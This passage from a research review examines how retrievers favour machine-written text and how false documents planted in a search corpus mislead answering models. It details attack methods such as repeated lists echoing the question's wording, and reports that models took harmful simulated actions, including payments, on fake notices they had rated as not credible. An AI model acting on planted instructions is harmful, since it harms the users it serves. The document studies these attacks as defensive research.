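The four retrievers that Dai and colleagues tested had also all gone through supervised training on MS MARCO, in which a retriever learns from passages that people have marked as relevant. To see whether this training matters, Xion and Nejdl used four retrievers that also exist in an unsupervised form, trained on text without such marks. The table gives Relative Δ for first place before and after training on MS MARCO. Negative values mean that the retriever favors machine text.

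| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| AugTriever, TQGen+ version | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever, All version | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Before the training, human text was ahead in four of the eight cases and machine text in the other four. Afterwards, machine text was ahead in seven. This counts against the simplest form of the perplexity hypothesis, because the unsupervised retrievers are also built on language models and should show the same preference.

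Xion and Nejdl overstate the shift toward machine text when they call it consistent. In three of the eight cases, the training moved the retriever toward human text. In all three, the retriever had started with an extreme preference for machine text, which the training reduced or reversed.

Much of the training in this experiment went badly, which is another reason for caution. Adding the human and machine scores gives the share of searches in which any relevant passage came first. For the All version of AugTriever on SciFact, this share fell from 47.4% to 9.3%, and it fell in all six cases where Xion and Nejdl did the training themselves. A retriever's preference is not very informative once it has mostly stopped finding the right passage. The results for Contriever are more reliable because they come from a public release that works well. The public release of E5, whose training included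 MS MARCO, also works well and ranks machine text higher, at −22.7% on SciFact and −29.4% on NQ320K.

A later, larger study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, April 2026), tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. Its measure, ΔNDSR@5, differs from Relative Δ. It weights the top five places as NDCG does, then subtracts the share of the weight held by machine text from the share held by human text, whether or not the passages are relevant. It runs from −1 to 1. If machine text holds the first, third and fifth places, the value is −0.28. A value of −0.10 means that machine text holds 55% of the weight and human text 45%.

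Five of the 13 retrievers had supervised training for search, and all five ranked machine text higher on all 14 datasets. Their averages were between −0.10 and −0.12, so the preference is consistent but moderate. The three unsupervised retrievers gave mixed results, as did the five general-purpose embedding models, which turn text into vectors for many tasks besides search. Among the embedding models, GTE ranked machine text higher on 13 of 14 datasets, while BCE ranked human text higher on 12 of 14. Because even the direction of the preference can differ between retrievers, anyone who runs a search system has to test the one it uses.

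Huang and colleagues then trained the three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO. Contriever's score on the MS MARCO dataset fell from +0.280, a strong preference for human text, to +0.012, almost no preference. Across the three retrievers and 14 datasets, 34 of the 42 values moved toward machine text. The other eight had all favored machine text before training, like the three exceptions in Xion and Nejdl's experiment. After training, 38 of the 42 values favored machine text. Together, the two studies suggest that training on MS MARCO moves retrievers toward a moderate preference for machine text, whichever kind of text they favored before.

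### How relevance labels can teach a style

Training on MS MARCO favors a machine's wording, even though people marked its passages as relevant because of what they say. Huang and colleagues trace this effect to differences in style between the passages marked relevant and the rest of the collection. Relevant passages tend to come from edited sources that give a clear answer. They have lower perplexity and use slightly rarer, more specific words, and machine rewrites differ from human text in the same two ways.

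The differences are small. Passages marked relevant are 0.21 standard deviations lower in perplexity than the rest, and machine-written versions are 0.27 standard deviations lower than human-written ones. The corresponding differences in word rarity are 0.05 and 0.15 standard deviations. But a retriever is trained on hundreds of thousands of examples and can learn even a weak pattern that helps distinguish relevant passages from the rest.

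Huang and colleagues show mathematically how this happens. Retrievers learn by scoring a relevant passage above passages that serve as wrong answers. For a question q, the best possible score for a passage with content m and surface style a is

$$s(q,m,a)=\log\frac{p_{+}(m\mid q)}{p_{-}(m\mid q)}+\log\frac{p_{+}(a\mid q,m)}{p_{-}(a\mid q,m)}+C(q)$$

where p₊ is how common something is among relevant passages, p₋ is how common it is among the wrong answers, and C(q) is the same for every passage. The first logarithm rewards suitable content. The other rewards style, and it disappears only if passages with the same content have the same mix of styles on both sides. Suppose polished wording appears in 60% of the relevant passages and 30% of the wrong answers with similar content. A polished passage then gains log(60/30), or 0.69, and an unpolished one loses 0.56. The retriever has made no error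 by the standard of its training data, because polish really does help to predict which passages people marked.

If this account is right, source bias should shrink when the wrong answers have the same style as the relevant passages. Huang and colleagues tested this by training three retrievers that differed only in their wrong answers. The first used passages that people had marked as relevant to other questions, so its right and wrong answers came from the same pool. Its average ΔNDSR@5 was −0.023. The second used similar-looking passages from the whole collection and averaged −0.109. The third used both kinds and averaged −0.097. This is the best evidence for the training-data account, because changing the supposed cause changed the bias as predicted. It isn't conclusive, since similar-looking passages are also harder to tell apart from the right answer, and Huang and colleagues accept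 that such differences may contribute.

In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) found the same kind of learning without comparing human and machine text. In one experiment, they put the meaningless mark "[X]" at the start of 90% of the relevant training documents and 10% of the others. The retrievers they trained on these documents had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked the mark. BM25, which doesn't learn from labels, didn't show this effect.

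They also examined three larger, already-trained retrievers. These ranked some documents higher regardless of the question, mostly broad, self-contained explanations of well-known topics. Fragments, practical instructions and niche material were harder to find even when relevant. A false document in the style of an encyclopedia entry might therefore have an advantage with these retrievers, whether a person or a model wrote it.

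### What remains of perplexity, and the role of length

In the training-data account, perplexity is one of several features that relevant passages and machine text happen to share. Huang and colleagues measured the correlation between perplexity and retrievers' scores over about 57.6 million search-document pairs. For the five supervised retrievers, it was between −0.033 and −0.021, so perplexity accounts for about a thousandth of the variation in scores. Word rarity had an even weaker correlation with the scores, at most 0.012.

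These figures measure something different from the −0.8 that Wang and colleagues reported, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Most documents in a collection are irrelevant to a given search, and these differences in topic outweigh any effect of style. A weak correlation across all documents could therefore hide a real effect between two versions of the same passage. The pair-by-pair test by Xion and Nejdl is more relevant to that comparison, and it found agreement near chance. Low perplexity is a reliable sign of machine text in these experiments, but it is a poor predictor of which version of a passage a retriever will rank higher.

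Length explains more of the preference for machine text. Machine versions in the 14 datasets are usually shorter than the originals, by up to 19%, and many dense retrievers favor short passages. Huang and colleagues therefore had another model write versions that were 3% to 45% longer than the human ones. The five supervised retrievers still ranked machine text higher in 64 of 70 cases, but the average preference shrank by about half, from −0.10 to −0.05. Some of that change may come from the switch of model, since Llama 2 wrote the short versions and a Qwen model wrote the long ones. But in a separate test on five datasets, rewrites by another Qwen model ranked above human text in every case, so the preference isn't limited to Llama 2's style.

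Other surface features can matter far more than who wrote the text. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that dense retrievers favor short documents, information near the beginning, repeated names and exact matches with the words of the question. Retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time when the alternative was built to combine several of these features but lacked the answer. A 55% to 45% split between human and machine text is small by comparison. A person can write a short document that repeats the question's words just as a model can.

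### A possible feedback loop

MS MARCO dates from 2016, before machine-written text was common on the web, so retrievers trained on it can learn to favour such text without training on any. This leaves open how training on machine-written text would affect them.

Xion and Nejdl trained their four unsupervised retrievers once on the human versions of SciFact and NQ320K and once on the machine versions. In all eight comparisons, training on machine text shifted the result toward machine text. The biggest change was in Contriever's Relative Δ on NQ320K, which was +96.4% after training on human passages and −49.7% after training on Llama 2's versions of the same passages. But one of the eight retrievers trained on machine text still ranked human text higher.

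A retriever that ranks machine text higher could create a feedback loop. It shows more machine text to users, who click on what they see. If a company uses those clicks or the top results to choose relevant passages for its next training set, that set will contain more machine text than the last one. The next retriever would then favor machine text more strongly, and human text would become a little harder to find with each round.

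Xion and Nejdl tested only the training step. Their machine-trained retrievers learned from machine text alone, whereas a training set from the web would contain a mixture. The strength of the loop would depend on how much machine text gets into training sets and on whether companies correct for it. On NQ320K, all four retrievers ranked human text higher after training on it, which suggests that human training text can make retrievers favour human text. On SciFact, training on human text had no consistent effect.

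### From machine style to false claims

The rewrites in these experiments keep the meaning of the original. If a passage correctly says that Super Bowl 50 was played in Santa Clara, so does the model's rewrite. Any advantage the rewrite has in search comes from its style, and a rewrite of a true passage gains as much as a rewrite of a false one. Dai and colleagues warn that source bias could help misinformation spread, but they did not test misinformation.

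When a model rewords a person's falsehood, its version would probably have a similar advantage over the original, because retrievers don't check facts and the change in wording is of the same kind. But on the web, a false document mostly competes with true documents that have different content, length and vocabulary. These can easily differ from it in relevance by more than a small bonus for style, which changes the order only when the scores are close. If many of the true pages are also machine-written, the false document loses its advantage over them.

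The SQuAD pollution study comes closer to testing whether search favours machine-written text because it ran retrievers on false passages, some edited by people and others by a model. But the two sets of edits make different false claims, so the study doesn't compare human and machine wording of the same claim.

For a direct test, researchers could have a model paraphrase the human-written falsehoods that Chen and Shu collected, without making them more persuasive, and do the same with a true document on each question. The difference in search ranking between the original and paraphrased falsehoods would measure the advantage of machine style for false text, and the same comparison for the true documents would show whether that advantage differs for true text.

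Adding the false versions to the corpus one at a time would also help. The standard test makes the machine and human versions compete, which detects a preference well but measures risk poorly. Someone planting a false report about the Super Bowl would normally publish it without a human-written version alongside it, so the risk depends on how often each version gets into the top five among the documents already there. Suppose the machine version gets in for 62 questions out of 100 and the human version for 60. The machine version could still win most of the head-to-head contests, but choosing it would gain the attacker only two more questions.

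## Testing which false documents mislead the answering model

The answering model may still answer correctly when the retriever returns a false document, because it usually receives true passages as well and may have learned the right answer in training. To test whether the model adopts machine-written falsehoods more often than human-written ones, researchers have to give it equal numbers of each. They also have to separate the model's effect from the retriever's, because a document can do more harm just because the retriever returns it more often.

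### Tracing wrong answers to a passage

In one test in the SQuAD pollution study, Pan and colleagues left out the retriever. For each question, they gave the answering model the true Wikipedia passage and three false versions of it. A person had edited one version, and the gap-filling model BART-FG had edited the other two, replacing every name, date and number in one and three phrases per sentence in the other. When the answering model was wrong, the researchers checked which false passage its answer came from.

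Most of the wrong answers came from the machine-edited passages, but there were two of those and only one human-edited passage. If all three were equally misleading, the two machine-edited passages would account for two thirds of the errors. If they instead accounted for 60 out of 100 errors, each would have caused 30 on average, while the human-edited passage would have caused 40. Pan and colleagues also use equal shares for the three passages as their baseline, and they conclude that people had no advantage over BART-FG.

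Even this comparison is biased toward the machine-generated passages, because a passage can cause an error only if it gives a wrong answer to the question asked. For example, the human edit of the Super Bowl passage kept the true score of 24–10, so if the question is about the score and the model copies it from that passage, the answer counts as correct.

Differences in how often each kind of false passage changes the answer could greatly affect the results. Suppose that human edits change the answer to 50% of the questions, the phrase version changes 60%, and the version that replaces every name changes 90%. If the model copies from all three equally often, the human passages will cause only a quarter of the errors. These percentages are invented, but the real ones may well differ in the same direction for questions about names and dates, because one machine version replaced every name and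 date, while the human editors only had to make one more edit than the passage had sentences. A fairer test would include only the questions whose answers all three false passages had changed.

Pan and colleagues explain the result differently. They found it surprising because people made subtle edits that require real understanding, such as "every day but Sunday". They suggest that such subtlety was unnecessary on SQuAD, where most questions are shallow and most answers are names, dates or numbers, so replacing the names is enough to produce a wrong answer.

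Both explanations are probably partly right. Separating them would require people and a model to change the same number of facts. If the shallow questions are the reason, human-written documents should then mislead the answering model about as often as machine-written ones on simple questions, and more often on questions that require reasoning. If the unequal editing is the reason, human-written documents should mislead it more often than before even on simple questions.

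Comparing the two machine methods suggests that it matters a lot which facts are changed. In a separate experiment, Pan and colleagues added each machine-edited set to a corpus of one million passages. The set with replaced names had slightly fewer passages, but it lowered exact match (EM) by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points more than the other set, depending on the answering model. BART-FG wrote both sets, so human or machine authorship does not explain the difference.

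The answering models also did fairly well when false passages appeared alongside the true one. On a sample of 500 questions, five models scored between 61.2% and 75.0% when they saw the true passage with its three false versions, and between 77.1% and 87.3% when they saw it with three passages unrelated to the question. Heavy editing may have made the false versions less misleading, because a version that no longer mentions Super Bowl 50 doesn't look like an answer to a question about it.

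All five are older models that can only copy an answer from a passage, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The problem of counting errors per passage would be the same with a current model.

### One false document per question

In the GPT-3.5 pollution study, the corpus received one false document for each question, under each of the four settings. The researchers tested two retrievers, BM25 and the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, with two answering models. One was GPT-3.5 itself, which read the top ten passages. The other was Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), an older model that reads 100 passages together. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* gives these EM scores, in percent:

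| Questions | Retriever and answering model | No false documents | Honest error | Revised human article | Written to a false claim | Ten restatements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Dense, FiD | 49.7 | 47.4 | 42.8 | 42.3 | 30.5 |
| General | Dense, GPT-3.5 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 27.3 | 30.1 | 23.7 |
| General | BM25, FiD | 41.2 | 39.3 | 32.4 | 32.9 | 14.6 |
| General | BM25, GPT-3.5 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 19.2 | 22.6 | 3.5 |
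| COVID-19 news | Dense, FiD | 23.6 | 20.1 | 19.3 | 15.7 | 11.7 |
| COVID-19 news | Dense, GPT-3.5 | 20.5 | 16.8 | 15.4 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| COVID-19 news | BM25, FiD | 29.0 | 18.9 | 23.1 | 13.5 | 9.1 |
| COVID-19 news | BM25, GPT-3.5 | 32.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 | 13.4 | 8.6 |

The study allows only an indirect comparison of human and machine prose, between the revised articles, which are mostly human-written, and the documents that GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch to support the same false answer. On the general questions, the revised articles did more harm in three of the four systems, by up to 3.4 points, and slightly less in the fourth. On the news questions, the documents written from scratch did more harm in all four systems, by 1.6 to 11.3 points.

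On news questions, how often the retriever returns each type of false document doesn't fully explain the difference in damage. The dense retriever put some part of a revised article in the top ten for 40.4% of the questions, and a wholly generated document for only 18.6%. Yet the generated documents reduced GPT-3.5's correct answers by 6.7 points, compared with 5.1 for the revised articles.

The passages retrieved from machine-written documents may be more likely to contain the false claim, which would explain this result without assuming that the model finds machine prose more convincing. The system cuts documents into 100-word passages, and the study counts a question as reached if any passage from a false document is in the top ten. A minimally revised article is mostly unchanged journalism, so some of its passages may not contain the false claim, whereas a document written to support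 the claim is likely to repeat it throughout.

The ten restatements did the most harm in every row of the table, even though they are only numbered lists. With BM25, much of this harm occurred because the retriever ranked the lists highly. They repeat the words of the question, and they reached the top ten for 96.8% of the general questions, compared with 29.4% for the documents written to a false claim.

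The dense retriever allows a cleaner comparison because, on the general questions, it put the lists and the documents written to a false claim in the top ten about equally often (for 48.9% and 49.7% of questions). The lists lowered GPT-3.5's score by 13.5 points and the other documents by 7.1. Since retrieval rates were similar, most of this difference must come from how the model used the documents. However, the lists filled two passages per question on average and the other documents 1.1, so the model may sometimes have seen two false passages instead of one.

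On the news questions, the lists had no such advantage once retrieved. They reached the top ten about three times as often as the documents based on a false claim (54.7% compared with 18.6%), but lowered GPT-3.5's score by less than twice as many points (11.2 compared with 6.7).

These results suggest that a false document doesn't need to read like a good article to mislead an answering model. The lists are fluent in the strict sense that each sentence is grammatical, but they have no introduction, sources or story. They repeat the answer in words close to the question's. Low perplexity could still have played a part, since repetitive text tends to be very predictable and the study didn't measure perplexity. A person could write such a list in a few minutes.

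The honest errors lowered scores by at most 2.3 points on the general questions, but by 3.5 to 12.8 points on the news questions. One likely reason is that GPT-3.5 had less information about the news, so more of its documents were false. There was also less true evidence to offset the false documents. Even without them, the dense retriever's top 100 passages contained the accepted answer for only 57.8% of the news questions, compared with 82.7% of the general ones.

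Some of the lost points may come from wrong answers other than the planted one. GPT-3.5 is also several generations behind current models, so the scores in the table don't measure how much harm the same documents would do today.

### A generated text against a retrieved passage

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, tested the answering model's choice more directly. They prepared two texts of about 100 words for each of about 12,400 questions that people had asked Google and 20,150 quiz questions. One was the Wikipedia passage that the dense retriever Contriever ranked first, and the other was a background text that a language model wrote to answer the question.

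The answering model first answered each question twice, once from each text alone. Tan and colleagues kept a question only if each answer appeared in its text and exactly one of the two was correct. They then gave the model both texts together, in random order, and checked which answer it chose.

When only the retrieved passage was right, the models scored between 15% and 22%, although each had answered all of these questions correctly when given that passage alone. When only the generated text was right, they scored between 71% and 95%. On the Google questions, GPT-4 scored 17.7% in the first case and 91.3% in the second.

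To measure the preference, Tan and colleagues define

$$\text{DiffGR}=\frac{\rho_{\text{gen}}-\rho_{\text{ret}}}{\rho_{\text{gen}}+\rho_{\text{ret}}}$$

where ρ_gen is the share of answers that match the one from the generated text and ρ_ret is the share that match the one from the retrieved passage. The value is 1 if the model always follows the generated text, −1 if it always follows the retrieved passage, and 0 if it follows each equally often. A value of 0.50 means that the difference between the two shares is half of their sum. Then ρ_gen is three times ρ_ret, and three answers in four come from the generated text. In general, the generated text's share of these answers is (1 + DiffGR)/2.

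The Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters had a DiffGR of 0.50 on questions where only the retrieved passage was right, meaning it took its answer from the wrong text three times out of four. Switching the retriever to BM25 barely changed the value, to 0.51. When people had picked out the Wikipedia passage that answered the question, the value was still 0.47, so 73% of answers came from the wrong text.

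The preference did less harm overall than these figures suggest. Only the retrieved passage was correct for about 8% to 9% of all questions, while only the generated text was correct for 11% to 13%. Among GPT-4's conflicts on the quiz questions, the generated text was right 72% of the time, so following it would often have helped. The preference becomes dangerous when someone writes the text to deceive.

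#### Possible reasons for the preference

A model may favor text that it wrote or that agrees with its answer from memory. Tan and colleagues tested this with questions for which the model's answer from memory differed from the answers in both texts. GPT-4 still followed its own text in 66% of cases and the retrieved passage in 19%. When Llama 2 13B had written the text, GPT-4 followed it in 59% of cases and the retrieved passage in 29%. It gave its answer from memory less than 3% of the time. A match with its own style may therefore strengthen GPT-4's preference for generated text, but most of that preference remained when another model wrote the text.

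The generated texts were also more similar to the questions than the retrieved passages were. Tan and colleagues scored each sentence by dividing the number of different words it shared with the question by the number of different words in the two combined, and gave each text the score of its highest-scoring sentence. For the quiz questions on which the generated text was wrong, generated texts averaged 0.37 and retrieved passages 0.18. The models generally preferred the generated text more as this gap widened.

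In one of their examples, the question is what the Allies in the First World War called the defense line that the Germans called the Siegfried Line. According to the Wikipedia passage, the British called it the "Hindenburg Line" and the other Allies adopted the name. The generated text first states, in almost the same words as the question, that the Allies called the line the "Westwall" during World War I. It then dates the line's construction to 1936 to 1940, which makes that answer impossible. A careful reader could reject the generated text without knowing any history, but its answer is easier to copy than the one in the Wikipedia passage.

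The evidence on similarity is only correlational. The researchers tried to vary similarity directly, but had trouble getting models to write texts that answered a question without resembling it.

They did run an experiment on completeness. Wikipedia passages often stop in the middle of a sentence because retrieval systems cut articles to a fixed length, while the generated texts were complete. Tan and colleagues had the models write longer texts, cut those to the length of the Wikipedia passages, and compared them with the complete versions. They kept only questions for which the versions were about equally similar to the question. On the Google questions, this changed the share of answers from the wrong generated text as follows:

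| Generated text | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 80% |
| Cut at the end of a sentence | 74% | 63% |
| Cut anywhere | 74% | 61% |

Generated text was less convincing when it was cut off before finishing its point, and whether the last sentence was complete made little difference. On the quiz questions, cutting the text off had about as large an effect for Llama 2 but a small one for GPT-3.5. In every case, the models still followed the generated text more than half the time.

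That remaining preference may not be a preference for machine writing. A generated text that loses its ending still has its beginning, but a Wikipedia passage may lack both. More importantly, the model wrote its text to answer the question, which Wikipedia's editors had never seen. A person writing 100 words to answer it would also have produced a complete text close to the question's wording. The experiment shows only that a short text written for a question can beat a piece of a longer article.

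The generated texts were wrong by accident. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with deliberate falsehoods, with people and a model each writing 100 words to support the same wrong answer. It would also need current models, because GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all date from 2023 or earlier.

### Does the style matter?

If a machine's wording affects the answering model, changing the style of a text should change how often the model follows it. For MisBench, Peng and colleagues had LLaMA-3-70B write each false claim in six styles. They first found the questions that each answering model could answer correctly from memory. They then showed the model one false text and asked it to choose among several answers, including the true one, the false one and "unsure".

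The false texts were very effective in all styles. Counting only answers that gave either the remembered truth or the planted falsehood, every model gave the truth less than 20% of the time on single-fact questions. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The style that misled the models most depended on the question. For questions about a single fact, it was texts written like encyclopedia entries or scientific references. For questions that combine two facts, such as where the director of a film was born, news reports and confidently worded texts were more misleading. Peng and colleagues rescaled these results to make the differences between styles easier to see, so their chart shows which styles misled the models more but not by how much.

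They suggest that formal texts do well on single-fact questions because they share more wording with the question and have lower perplexity. Their own measurements show a problem with this:

| Style | Perplexity, one fact | Longest shared phrase, one fact | Perplexity, two facts | Longest shared phrase, two facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | 6.22 | 3.51 words | 5.44 | 3.58 words |
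| Scientific reference | 6.63 | 3.48 words | 6.03 | 3.51 words |
| News report | 6.95 | 2.71 words | 6.57 | 2.32 words |
| Confident tone | 8.23 | 2.82 words | 7.46 | 2.82 words |

The formal, encyclopedia-style texts had lower perplexity and more shared wording for both kinds of question, but they misled the models more only for the single-fact questions. If either property made a text convincing, these texts should have misled the models more for both kinds. Shared wording could still matter for simple questions, where the model only has to find a matching sentence.

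Peng and colleagues also gave the models a true text and a false one together, both written by LLaMA-3-70B. The models generally favored the true text when they could already answer the question correctly, and larger models did so more strongly. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the models usually favored the false generated text over the true Wikipedia passage. The comparison is loose because Tan and colleagues used questions that the generated text got wrong, often because the model lacked the relevant knowledge. But the difference fits the idea that true text does better when it is as complete and direct as its false competitor.

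One model wrote everything in MisBench, so these effects come from style rather than from who wrote the text. People can also use these styles, such as that of an encyclopedia.

### Misleading posts from Reddit

Researchers made most of the false documents in these experiments themselves, but Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, used posts from the discussion site Reddit. They collected 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, sorted the ratings into true and false, and gathered 16,331 posts related to the claims. People presumably wrote most of the posts, though nobody checked this.

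GPT-4 judged the claim using one post at a time. Zeng and colleagues labeled a post misleading if it led to the wrong verdict. Only 11% of the posts were misleading, 16% led to the right verdict, and GPT-4 judged the rest unrelated. Few of the misleading posts contained an outright falsehood. In one case, GPT-4 treated an opinion as a fact. In another, it confused a claim about 2010 with a post about the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

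The researchers tested eight models and warned them that the posts might be wrong or irrelevant. The table gives the accuracy of five of them in percent, where random guessing would score 50:

| Model | No posts | Top five posts from a search | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 58.9 | 26.9 |
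| o4-mini | 63.7 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

When given only misleading posts, all eight models did worse than guessing. Their scores fell by an average of 43.5% relative to their scores without posts. Zeng and colleagues report 46.5%, which is the average without the smallest model, OLMo-1B. Reasoning step by step before answering didn't protect DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, whose scores fell by 45% and 48%.

The last column exaggerates the danger because the researchers chose posts that had accompanied a wrong answer. GPT-4 may also have misjudged some of the claims for reasons unrelated to the post. The result is still informative about the other models, which made many of the same mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also agreed well with GPT-4 about which posts were misleading.

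The search results are closer to ordinary use. At least one of the top five posts was misleading for 44.8% of the claims, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 12.2 points. Irrelevant posts may have caused some of that drop. In a small test with four people and 64 claims, the posts helped the two people with little political knowledge and made no difference to the two experts, but the models did worse when given the posts.

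The study shows that ordinary posts can mislead capable models, even though the people who wrote them weren't targeting a question or writing for a machine. It has no machine-written set to compare with the posts, so it can't show whether a model's posts would have been more misleading.

### Credibility ratings and what models do

In the most recent comparison, by Kanaan and colleagues in October 2026, models separated fact-checked falsehoods from credible news much more clearly than they separated generated stories from genuine information. Most of the generated stories turned out to be true, so the result provides little evidence about machine-written falsehoods.

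The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation. Fact-checked claims often begin with phrases such as "Says X claims" or name a well-known politician, which might have helped the models identify them. But the average gap between credible news and fact-checked claims on the seven-point scale hardly changed when the researchers removed claims with these features or quotations. It was 2.22 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.07 for Gemma-2-27B. The models may still have recognized some claims from their training. The generated stories also differed in form, as most read like institutional announcements, which are rare among fact-checked claims.

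A later experiment in the same study avoided the problem of true stories by using the 196 false notices about payments, passwords and schedules. For comparison, it also used 104 false claims from fact-checking archives and 100 fraudulent text messages, all meant to get the reader to do something. Five models rated each item's credibility, and then a user asked them to act on it with simulated tools, for example by making a payment.

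The models rated the generated notices 0.25 points more credible than the fact-checked claims and 1.06 points more credible than the text messages, but they weren't significantly more likely to take the harmful action. They took it 5 percentage points less often with the generated notices than with the fact-checked claims (95% confidence interval from 11 points lower to 1 point higher), and 1 point more often than with the text messages (from 4 points lower to 7 points higher).

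These sets differ in content as well as origin, and people may not have written all of the text messages. In a sample of 50 fact-checked claims, only 30 contained a concrete instruction. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of authorship. Carrying out a task is also different from answering a question. But the experiment does show that a higher credibility rating need not mean more harm.

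In the same study, models still carried out the harmful request in 27% to 99% of cases after rating a generated notice's credibility 3 or lower. Rewriting notices to look more like obvious scams lowered their credibility rating by almost one point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. Harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points when the researchers didn't ask for a rating.

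Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest of the five models, acted on the fewest false notices, 29% when it rated them first and 48% when it did not. The other four acted on at least 72% and 91%, respectively. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every request involving a password or payment, but acted on 48% of the notices about schedules, places and procedures, which it had rated only 1.7 on average.

The user's request mattered far more than these changes in wording. When users forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, rather than to take the specific action, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. Legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion, so the models were generally more cautious but no better at telling false notices from real ones.

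## Measuring what larger numbers and known questions add

A model can write ten versions of a false passage about Super Bowl 50 almost as easily as one, so the harm it does depends partly on how much the extra versions add. The SQuAD pollution study measured this by adding false passages to a large corpus and counting the wrong answers.

### Five ways of polluting a million passages

Pan and colleagues started from a clean corpus of one million Wikipedia passages. It included the 2,036 passages that the test questions are about, and every false document is an altered version of one of these. People made one set, and the gap-filling model BART-FG made the others. The researchers polluted the corpus in five ways, each time starting again from the clean version:

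| Set | What changed | False documents | Versions per true passage (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human edits | Whatever the worker chose | 2,023 | 1 |
| Phrases replaced | Three phrases in each sentence | 19,796 | 10 |
| Names replaced | Every name, place, date and number | 18,233 | 9 |
| Combined | The three sets above together | 40,052 | 20 |
| Targeted | The answers to the test questions | 10,101 | 5 |

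BM25 then picked five passages for each question, and an answering model copied its answer from them. Five models took the test, with these exact match (EM) scores in percent:

| Corpus | RoBERTa | SpanBERT | Longformer | ELECTRA | DeBERTa-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.72 | 55.58 | 56.40 | 55.41 | 62.30 |
| Human edits | 48.47 | 51.20 | 52.39 | 51.43 | 58.16 |
| Phrases replaced | 46.07 | 46.47 | 47.69 | 45.84 | 50.88 |
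| Names replaced | 42.23 | 44.01 | 45.25 | 43.40 | 48.74 |
| Combined | 41.96 | 44.18 | 44.93 | 42.69 | 48.14 |
| Targeted | 25.29 | 25.55 | 26.92 | 25.42 | 29.52 |

The human edits did the least damage to all five models, lowering their scores by 4.0 to 5.3 percentage points. Replacing names lowered scores by 11.2 to 13.6 points. But there were nine times as many machine-generated falsehoods as human ones, so the larger drop does not show that the machine's falsehoods are two or three times as harmful.

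Pan and colleagues describe the pollution as 0.2% to 4.0% of the corpus, which makes it sound more diluted than it was, because nearly all of the million passages have nothing to do with any test question. For a question about Super Bowl 50, the one true passage competes with one, nine or twenty false versions of itself.

### Loss per thousand documents

Dividing the loss by the number of documents seems like an easy way to correct for the difference in size. For DeBERTa-V3, the most accurate of the five models, it gives:

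| Set | Points of EM lost | False documents | Points lost per 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human edits | 4.14 | 2,023 | 2.0 |
| Phrases replaced | 11.42 | 19,796 | 0.6 |
| Names replaced | 13.56 | 18,233 | 0.7 |
| Combined | 14.16 | 40,052 | 0.4 |
| Targeted | 32.78 | 10,101 | 3.2 |

Now the human edits look almost three times as harmful as the replaced names. This comparison isn't fair either, because it assumes each additional document does as much harm as the one before.

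The combined set did little more harm than the names-replaced set, although it contains that whole set plus 21,819 more documents, including every human edit. It lowered DeBERTa's score by only 0.60 points more, and SpanBERT did slightly better with it than with the names-replaced set. The human edits lowered DeBERTa's score by 4.14 points when they were the only false documents, but lowered it almost no further when the corpus already held nine false versions of each passage.

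The human edits therefore have a high loss per thousand at least partly because there is only one per passage. A fair comparison would use one names-replaced version per passage, and its result would depend on how quickly the damage per version falls as versions are added. If nine versions do nine times the damage of one, a single version would cause a loss of 1.5 points, much less than a human edit. If the first version does a third of the total damage, it would cause a loss of 4.5 points, slightly more than a human edit.

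Pan and colleagues varied the number of documents for the names-replaced and targeted sets. EM fell steadily as the number rose, and it fell faster for the targeted documents. But they didn't vary the number of human edits, and their test with one human-edited and two machine-edited versions per question doesn't show what effect that would have.

### How extra versions crowd out the true passage

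The table gives the percentage of questions for which the retriever's top five passages included the true one, and the percentage for which at least one of the five contained a made-up answer to the question. It covers BM25 and a dense retriever, ColBERT-V2, each with DeBERTa as the answering model.

| Corpus | BM25: true passage | BM25: false answer | BM25: EM | ColBERT: true passage | ColBERT: false answer | ColBERT: EM |
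|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.97 | – | 62.30 | 80.40 | – | 67.54 |
| Human edits | 74.21 | 44.58 | 58.16 | 75.91 | 43.71 | 59.02 |
| Phrases replaced | 49.50 | 46.54 | 50.88 | 47.50 | 48.00 | 49.17 |
| Names replaced | 48.88 | 48.79 | 48.74 | 44.34 | 50.01 | 46.41 |
| Combined | 45.60 | 53.45 | 48.14 | 42.69 | 55.12 | 45.46 |
| Targeted | 45.70 | 72.86 | 29.52 | 40.09 | 74.56 | 28.93 |

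With the human edits, BM25 returned a false answer for 44.58% of the questions, but it returned the true passage almost as often as before (74.21% compared with 75.97%). DeBERTa could still copy from the true passage and lost only 4.14 points.

The names-replaced set had nine times as many documents, but it raised the share of questions with a false answer in the top five only slightly, to 48.79%. The share with the true passage in the top five changed much more, falling to 48.88%, so the extra versions did most of their harm by displacing the true passage.

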